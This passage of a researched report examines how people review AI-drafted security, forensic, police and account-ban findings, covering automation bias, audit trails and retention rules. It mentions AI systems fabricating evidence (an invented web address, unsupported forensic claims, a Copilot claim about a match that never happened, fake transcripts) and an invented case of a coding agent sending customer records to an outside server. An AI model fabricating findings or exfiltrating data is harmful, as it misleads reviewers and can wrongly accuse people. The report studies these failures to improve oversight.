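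*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes a case from a university's security operations centre, where staff check network alerts. One alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The centre's AI assistant called the request malicious, because it matched a known pattern and a reputation service had reports against the sender, and recommended isolating the web server. The assistant's report was plausible, and an analyst who read nothing else might well have approved it. Instead, the analyst told the assistant to examine the actual traffic, which turned out to be only a request for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)".

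People who read only a summary have the same trouble noticing missing evidence as a second model does. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reader of an AI-drafted legal document can look up a fabricated citation, but has to redo the research to find a ruling the draft leaves out.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

The best evidence on sign-off in daily work comes from the same university. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), six experienced analysts used a later version of the assistant on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. The study compared the assistant's draft reports with the reports the analysts filed.

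Human reviewers kept some or all of the draft's text in 91 per cent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. They often filed the evidence almost unchanged and deleted the proposed action.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
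| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

(Some of these counts follow from the paper's totals.)

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards benign. They overturned none of the assistant's 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but the table would look the same if the assistant and the analyst had both missed an attack. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study can't show how many of the assistant's errors the analysts accepted.

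Sign-off did protect some innocent machines. In seven cases, an analyst cleared something the assistant had called malicious. In one of them, the assistant had reported malware as present on the machine when the alert only cited it as an example. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. Most depended on how much a sender's clean reputation should count against a suspicious pattern.

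The analysts also knew things that the assistant couldn't look up. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign concerned the same kind of private network tunnel, which students on a university network often set up themselves.

The analysts caught one fabrication, a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered it only by asking where it had come from. On 26 alerts, the analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing. They may have had good reasons, but a later reader of those reports would not know the assistant had been unsure.

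Analysts hardly used the assistant until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The model could produce only text, so it could not have faked a screenshot, and analysts could quickly verify each lookup. But a screenshot doesn't show that the assistant consulted the right page or interpreted it correctly.

The estimated time saving of 30 to 50 per cent is uncertain because it depends partly on the analysts' estimates of how long they took without the assistant. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per alert with it, against an estimated 15 without. Another took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant.

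In the earlier study, the assistant's builders handled eight alerts both by hand and with the assistant. They reported a saving of about 40 per cent, though their table shows a 36 per cent saving in total time. Using the assistant took 56 per cent less time than working by hand when they had done the manual attempt first, but only 4 per cent less when they had used the assistant first. Much of the apparent gain on individual alerts therefore came from seeing the same alert twice.

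*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a user study of a different assistant, one that suggests what context to look up when checking an alert. With its help, participants classified alerts 21.1 per cent more accurately and in 24 per cent less time, though in a few cases accepting a suggestion led them to a worse decision.

### How large is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice (errors of commission) and missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out (errors of omission). A reviewer of misuse cases makes an error of commission by approving a false accusation, and an error of omission by closing a real case that the model dismissed.

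Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Correct suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced it compared with no advice.

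People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI, and could choose to consult a language model. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx.

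A study of AI-drafted messages to patients more closely resembles sign-off, because the physicians had to approve or edit finished text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without edits, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

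*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw the AI's estimate and could then change their own. The researchers counted changes that crossed a threshold of 25 per cent. In 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times (about 7 per cent), and correct advice fixed a wrong judgement 29 times. The 7 per cent isn't comparable with the radiologists' error rates on wrong suggestions, because it is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them.

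Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online participants judged unfamiliar cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task less often than the general public did. A provider's trained reviewers should therefore do better than most experimental volunteers, although the radiologists were also experts.

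When misuse is rare, even fairly careful reviewers can't make up for a weak investigator. In the SIR-Bench example where 1 per cent of cases are real, the investigator flagged 97 real cases and 2,633 false alarms. If reviewers cleared 60 per cent of the false alarms and kept every real case, only about 8 per cent of the remaining accusations would be true. Reviewers would have to clear 96 per cent of the false alarms for half of the remaining accusations to be true.

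### Forensic and police reports

AI-drafted forensic reports can contain many errors for a reviewer to correct. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) broke six reports on phone evidence from two cases into 612 claims, and 163 of them (27 per cent) had no support in the evidence. One of the cases contained no facts worth reporting, but the models still produced findings. These figures don't show how many of the errors an investigator would catch before signing.

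Studies of police reports offer a more direct test of supervisors. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran a randomised trial in a medium-sized police department and found that AI drafting did not help officers write reports faster. In a later experiment by Adams and others, 92 experienced supervisors from across the US evaluated 80 reports without knowing which had been drafted with AI. Officers had used AI to draft 20 of them, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology.

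The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also rated them as less complete, as expected from a tool that works only from a transcript of the recording. Yet they approved about 22 per cent of reports in both groups. Reviewers may notice a weakness when a form prompts them to rate it, but not consider it when deciding whether to approve the report.

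The evidence for a difference in accuracy is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.038, but this was one of several comparisons, and the reports didn't differ clearly in overall quality. The supervisors also had no independent record of each incident, so they could rate only how accurate a report seemed.

Some evidence favours such tools. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another system, reports that experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which had AI help. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology, 4.20 against 3.97, but better terminology doesn't make an accusation more likely to be true.

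Reviewers may filter obvious errors better than subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to compare drafts clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts had 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69. However, some omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. If the same happens with misuse cases, case files that pass review will contain fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder to spot.

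### Tumbler Ridge: agreeing on the account but not on the police

Reviewers can agree that an account broke the rules and still disagree about what to do next. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, says about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Management only banned the account, because the activity didn't meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

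On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and wounded at least 25. In the letter to the Canadian minister 16 days later, O'Leary explained that the more flexible referral criteria account for users who may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months before the letter, so the change was not simply a response to the shooting. O'Leary also promised further changes in light of the attack. In April, OpenAI described a separate stage for cases with signs of serious harm, in which staff investigate in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria.

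Even with a more accurate investigator model, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the conversations justified a call to the police. It has since lowered its threshold for making that call, so it would now treat the same conversations differently. The lower threshold should lead the police to more people who are planning violence, but also to more people who are writing fiction or venting. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts like this one it reviewed, so outsiders can't estimate how many innocent people the new criteria would affect.

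We can therefore learn little from this case about how accurate model investigators are. The automated system flagged the account, and people made the decision. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether a language model wrote a summary or recommendation for them. This is also a single case that became public because of its terrible outcome, and knowing that outcome makes the warning signs look clearer now than they may have looked in June 2025.

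### When software also handles the appeal

Meta users complain that they can't reach a person at all. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation published in July. In March, Meta had announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including some who did that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

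One couple, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not appeal again. The founder of a community group lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but Meta acted only after the newspaper intervened.

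Meta replied that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new system. But Meta's figures are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. If staff wrongly ban ten accounts per 1,000 decisions, 13 per cent fewer would be 8.7, and total wrongful bans would still rise if the new tools made twice as many decisions. Meta also didn't say how often its AI corrects a wrongful ban on appeal.

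The reports establish that Meta made serious mistakes and that at least some users struggled to get them corrected. They don't establish an error rate, since a petition can't show how many of its signers were innocent. They also don't show that language models wrote the findings behind these bans.

In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a company claimed that Anthropic had cut off all of its more than 60 accounts without explanation and that it could appeal only through an online form. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans.

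Anthropic therefore reversed about 3.3 per cent of the bans that users appealed, or 0.12 per cent of all bans. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as Anthropic reversed appealed bans, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans, compared with the 1,700 that Anthropic reversed. The true number could be much lower than 47,000, because fraudsters with disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, or higher, if Anthropic wrongly rejected many appeals. The totals also don't separate decisions by people from decisions by software.

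An appeal is most useful when it brings in new evidence, such as the contractor's agreement with the hospital supplier. If the same model rereads the same case file, it will probably repeat its mistake.

### The provider's staff or the customer's?

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go to the customer's own staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic writes that a person still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but that many customers want their own employees to do this. Some customers handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that outsiders aren't allowed to see.

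The customer's staff also know what is normal in their organisation, as the university analysts did with the students' tunnels. They can ask a colleague whether the company ordered a security test. The provider would have to ask the customer and might not know whether to believe the answer.

But the customer's reviewers may have an interest in the outcome. In a five-person firm like the contractor, the person who receives the alert could be the one who tried to take the files. A customer also can't see whether the same stolen key or method appears in another company's records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

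No published study seems to compare the accuracy of the two arrangements. For most accounts, it would make sense for the customer to supply the facts about permission and roles. If an alert implicates the customer's own management, someone outside the company should decide.

### What the law requires

Three European laws require some form of human involvement, but none covers every misuse investigation.

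| Provision | Whom it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals by automated means alone | Bans such decisions unless a contract, consent or a specific law allows them. Under a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
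| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except most small companies | A free complaints system, in which qualified staff supervise decisions and software alone may not make them | 17 February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Originally 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses |

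Article 22 protects individuals, so it may not help a company that loses its account. Having a person click "approve" on every case doesn't exempt decisions from the article, because European regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An investigator model's verdict could presumably count too if reviewers nearly always follow it.

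Article 20 covers services that publish users' content, including Facebook and Instagram. If software alone rejected the appeal from the couple in Portugal, as Constantin reports, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 20. The article mostly doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot, although Anthropic reports under the Digital Services Act on some features of Claude's website.

Article 14 probably doesn't apply when an AI company investigates its own customers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include that. The list does include systems that help the police judge the reliability of evidence, so the article could matter once a case reaches them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such uses to December 2027 at the latest, so the date in force is worth checking before relying on Article 14.

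### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The best-supported approach is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites experimental evidence that this reduces over-reliance. A reviewer could read a neutral description and the main records, write down a verdict and only then open the model's. This takes longer, so a provider might reserve it for cases that could end in a ban or a police report. It also won't reveal missing records if the model chose what the reviewer reads.

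There is also good evidence for making the records easy to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Adding an explanation isn't a reliable substitute. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

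Telling people to look for errors may also help. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report distorted their memory of the incident. Looking for errors, or watching the body-camera footage, largely prevented this, although the researchers' conference abstract calls the protection partial. The participants had read an accurate version first, which a reviewer of misuse cases usually can't do.

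The evidence for limiting caseloads is weaker. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends managing workload so that reviewers have time to think. That is sensible, but no trial seems to have tested a specific limit for misuse reviewers. A provider would have to set its own by measuring how accuracy changes with the number of cases per shift.

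Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance as a bigger worry than hallucination. The paper proposes comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. Such a study would provide much of the missing evidence.

Tracking how often reviewers overrule the model is easy, but the rate alone doesn't show how well they review. A reviewer who overrules 5 per cent of verdicts may be doing excellent work if the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but poor work if it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The provider could tell the difference by planting cases with false findings or by reinvestigating some cases where the reviewer agreed with the model. It should also record the rates for accusations and dismissals separately, because a high overall rate can hide a failure to question one kind of verdict. At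 the university, the analysts changed a third of the assistant's verdicts but none of the benign ones.

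## What must the record of a machine-written case contain?

The university researchers could count the analysts' corrections only because they had both the assistant's drafts and the reports the analysts filed. If a provider keeps only the final case file, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer corrected five errors or approved the first draft unread.

With a good audit trail, an outsider can trace any statement in the case file back to an original record. The outsider can also start from the records and see what the investigator model left out. The second check is harder to arrange because it requires keeping material that the case file never mentions.

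### What an outsider needs

| Part of the record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Original prompts, replies, tool calls and results, in order and with identifiers | Whether the event happened, and what came before it |
| A link from each finding to its records, with a key to any labels | Whether the cited record supports the finding |
| A list of what the model did not receive | Whether the finding goes further than the evidence |
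| The model's exact version, settings and instructions, including notes from staff | Whether somebody steered the model towards an answer |
| Every search, including empty and failed ones | Whether "no sign of theft" rests on a completed search |
| Every draft, and each change with its author and reason | Who added or removed a statement |
| The decision, the rule behind it and the person who approved it | Whether the penalty follows from the findings |

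Yun and colleagues tested what happens when the key to an agent's citations is missing. They recommend that every exported agent log keep most of the items in the first three rows, as well as the channel through which each text arrived. Without the channel, a reader could mistake a sentence on a web page that begins "The account owner wants" for the owner's own words.

The agent's software has to record some of this during the session. If it does not store what the label in-7 refers to, a later investigation cannot recover that information.

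The record should also distinguish between the reasons supporting evidence may be missing. Suppose the contractor's agent had to cite a source for the address it sent the archive to. The agent may have cited records that don't contain the address, or it may have left the citation out. The case file can attribute either failure to the agent. But if the investigator never received the citations, the file should record that as a gap in the investigation, not as something the agent did.

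### One entry from the contractor's case

This invented entry covers one finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding 3, version 2 | At 14:07 on 10 November, the account's coding agent ran a command to send an archive of customer records to an outside address. The connection timed out. |
| Status | Supported |
| Records | Session 3, record 212 (command) and record 214 (result) |
| Supplied to the model | Sessions 1 to 3 in full, and 30 days of sign-in history |
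| Withheld | The detector's label, "data theft" |
| Not held by the provider | The outside server's log, and any agreement between the contractor and the hospital supplier |
| Model and instructions | Dated model version, instruction file 14, no notes from staff |
| Searches | 11, of which one failed (sign-ins by device) |
| First draft | "The account sent the customer archive to an outside server." |
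| Change | K. Brandt replaced "sent" after opening record 214. |
| Open question | Who gave the instruction? **Unresolved.** The session used the owner's password, which doesn't show who typed it. Needed: sign-ins by device. |
| Decision | Suspend the account and ask the contractor about a security test. Approved by L. Moreau at 17:05 on 11 November. |

The failed search matters as much as the successful ones. Because of it, no one can claim there were no sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, and the contractor can see which record might clear the firm. If that record arrives later, the provider should add a third version of the finding and keep the second, so readers can see which evidence each version rested on.

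### What hashes and provenance standards prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If a log's hash matches one taken on 11 November, the log has almost certainly not changed since then, though someone could have altered it earlier.

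To protect the order of the records as well, a provider can link the hashes in a chain:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>),

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If someone deletes record 214, which shows the failed connection, every later hash changes. But a person who controls the whole log can delete the record and then recalculate the chain. The protection works only if somebody else, such as the customer or a time-stamping service, already holds a recent hash.

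A hash cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it. The fake transcripts that METR found in the Hugging Face investigation could be hashed just like genuine ones. Yun and colleagues say that hashes help to detect alteration within a collection, but that the authenticity of its sources needs separate proof. US federal courts already use hashes in this limited way. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, but the other side can still dispute what the copy contains.

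Provenance standards define how to record where a statement came from. W3C PROV, from the body that sets web standards, describes things (entities), the processes that used or produced them (activities) and whoever was responsible (agents). In the contractor's case, the finding is an entity, the drafting run that used records 212 and 214 to produce it is an activity, and the investigator model and K. Brandt are agents. CASE, a similar standard for digital forensics, also covers how investigators handled each piece of evidence.

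A standard format lets an outsider's software follow these links, but whoever fills it in can still enter a false or incomplete history. The format is most useful for exposing statements that have no source. West Midlands Police used a claim from Microsoft's Copilot about disorder at an earlier match when preparing material for a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters. According to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), that match never took place. Anyone who had to link the claim to a match report would have discovered that there was no such match.

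### Why the model's explanation and a rerun aren't enough

The investigating model's explanation of how it reached its finding is only testimony, like the investigated model's account of its own actions. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, makes this point about police work in the same article. The reasoning a model writes before it answers has the same weakness, and some companies give customers only a summary of it. A provider should still keep the reasoning, labelled as the model's own text, because it can reveal a mistaken assumption that a reviewer can check.

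The record should contain the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Yun and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used a fixed random seed where the provider offered one, but they warn that even this doesn't guarantee identical answers from a hosted model.

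Running the investigation again may give a different result, partly because of rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from one moment to the next, and if "sent" and "tried to send" are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. The provider may also have updated the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, or retired the model. Some of the log records may have expired by the time the investigator searches them again.

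A rerun is a new test of how stable the finding is, and the provider should file it as one. An investigator that runs on the provider's own hardware with frozen software could come much closer to an exact repeat. A matching result would help to show that nobody had tampered with the output, but the model could make the same mistake both times.

### What happened with AI-drafted police reports

AI-drafted police reports are the closest thing to a tested practice. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts a report from the recorded audio of an encounter. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies or submits the text.

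The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against such reports, examined the product's records in July 2025 and found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window (EFF, 2025). An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The logs recorded little more than who had requested a draft and who had signed the statement.

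Even listing the reports was difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to do it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a line in each report disclosing the use of Draft One, so it was able to find more than 3,000 of them from December 2024 to March 2025 with a word search. Axon tracked which reports used the product and exported the list for a Colorado police department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

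Axon has since changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes an option, scheduled for release in December 2025, to keep the original draft. The option is off by default and available only to US agencies. Whether Draft One keeps its drafts now depends on how each police department sets it up. Administrators can also run a usage report covering all officers, a feature EFF had found missing.

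Draft One doesn't save the versions between the first draft and the final report, or the notes that an officer types or dictates before the model writes the draft, although the log shows that the officer added some. Suppose the draft states that a driver smelled of alcohol, and nobody mentions alcohol in the recording. A reader couldn't tell from the saved draft whether the officer supplied the detail or the model invented it. A misuse investigation would have the same gap if an analyst typed a theory into the investigator model and the provider kept only the reply.

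Some measures meant to ensure careful review would also mislead an auditor. A department can require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words in a draft, but moving words around counts as a change. An officer can copy up to half of a draft, in small pieces, before having to sign anything. A provider should keep the edits themselves, since neither the percentage of words changed nor a signature shows what the reviewer checked.

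California now requires some of these records by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, as Police1 reported, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to:

- name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote it fully or in part,
- have the officer sign to verify the facts,
- keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and
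- keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

A California agency that uses Draft One therefore has to turn on draft retention. It also has to be careful with a setting that deletes drafts along with their source recordings, because the law requires the agency to keep the draft as long as it keeps the report, and the recordings may expire sooner.

The law's requirements would be a reasonable minimum for misuse cases too. With the first draft and the final version, the contractor could see that "sent" had become "tried to send". But the law doesn't require a record of the model's version, its instructions or the intermediate edits, so the contractor couldn't see who made the change or why. Under the law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement. A provider could adopt the same rule, so that nobody can treat a sentence the reviewer deleted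 as the reviewer's opinion.

Prosecutors elsewhere are dealing with the issue without such a law. Those in King County, Washington, refuse police narratives written with AI, according to EFF. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November on an email to police agencies in Maricopa County, Arizona, about disclosing AI use.

### The Derbyshire inquiries

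Two inquiries in Derbyshire, England, show why the instructions to a model belong in the record. In June 2026, the county's police force announced a criminal investigation into an officer who had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that prosecutors were contacting defence teams about cases that might be affected. According to Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence*, the officer had allegedly asked for the most forceful statements possible and for documents that would help secure charges. By late August, prosecutors were reviewing several rape convictions, and nobody had been charged.

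Suppose an officer is accused of telling a model to make a statement more persuasive. The finished statement wouldn't reveal that instruction, since it may be persuasive because it is good. A complete history of the officer's prompts could confirm the allegation or clear the officer. The same applies when an employee of an AI company tells the investigator model to make the strongest case for a ban.

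In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, began investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for possible gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which cites the BBC, reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but barred officers from entering sensitive data. The watchdog had made no finding by late October. A case file needs reliable times for both a decision and its justification, because a model could write the justification afterwards.

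### Do the EU and US rules on records apply?

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that supply these systems to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay, and they may not be binding yet if that delay became law.

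The Act's logging requirements, like its duty of human oversight, probably don't cover an AI company's investigations of its own customers, though they could apply once a case is with the police. Even then, a log of the system's events needn't include a reviewer's edits or reasons.

In the US, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that amounts to expert opinion when no expert presents it. The party offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, according to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence*. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the responsible committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. The committee planned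 a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because courts can already apply the rules on expert testimony, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Rule 707 would apply if a prosecutor offered an investigator model's finding in federal court without an expert to explain it, but not to a provider's decision to close an account. In court, the provider would need the original records to show sufficient facts, error rates from tests on known cases to show a reliable method, and the list of searches to show that the model had applied the method properly. An expert witness would need much of the same material, so providers have good reason to keep it even if the rule never passes.

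### Keeping the evidence without keeping everything

Keeping every conversation indefinitely would give the most complete audit trail, but it would seriously intrude on users' privacy, because nearly all users are innocent and many discuss their health, their legal problems or their clients' secrets. It would also leave far more data for thieves to steal and litigants to obtain. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

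But short retention can hurt innocent people too. If a provider deletes logs after 30 days and the contractor appeals on day 40, the record of the failed connection may be gone while the accusation remains.

The best compromise is probably to keep everyone's logs briefly and preserve an account's records for longer once a flag becomes a case. If a provider with a million accounts opens 500 cases in a month, the longer retention affects 0.05 per cent of accounts. The preserved records should include the account's ordinary sessions, which may explain the suspicious ones. The provider should keep them until the time for an appeal or court case has passed. It also needs to preserve a small random sample of dismissed flags, or it can't estimate how many real cases it misses.

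Removing names is another option, but it can destroy the links that an outsider needs. In a June 2025 notice about a project that analyses Draft One data, Axon (2025) says it filters personal details out of summaries of the transcripts and may keep the summaries for up to seven years. Such summaries may be fine for improving a product, but nobody could use them to test an accusation against a particular person. For a misuse case, the provider could replace each name with its own code, used throughout the record, and have someone outside the investigation hold the list of names.

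### Who can examine logs that the customer holds?

When customers hold their own logs, as some now do with OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems, neither they nor the provider can reconstruct the whole case alone. Customers have the conversations, but the provider has the detector's version, instructions and thresholds. The provider has reason to keep these secret because attackers could use them to avoid detection.

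Suppose the contractor holds its logs and OpenAI sees only a high-severity alert for data theft. If OpenAI suspends the account, the contractor can send OpenAI the record of the failed connection. But OpenAI can't tell whether the contractor has edited that record unless the logging software sent OpenAI a hash when it wrote the entry. Such hashes would reveal almost nothing about the content if the software adds a secret random string to each record before hashing it. Without that string, someone could work out a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility.

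A guilty customer could also delete the log. The hashes would show that records once existed, but a missing log shouldn't count as proof of guilt, because routine deletion removes innocent customers' records too.

People who are neither the provider nor the customer have the least access to the records. An employee whom the contractor blames for the transfer would need the employer's log, and the patients or clients named in the archive may never learn that a log exists. An independent examiner could inspect both the provider's and the customer's records in confidence, much as METR is doing for Anthropic's own incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a procedure for giving anyone that access in a customer's case.
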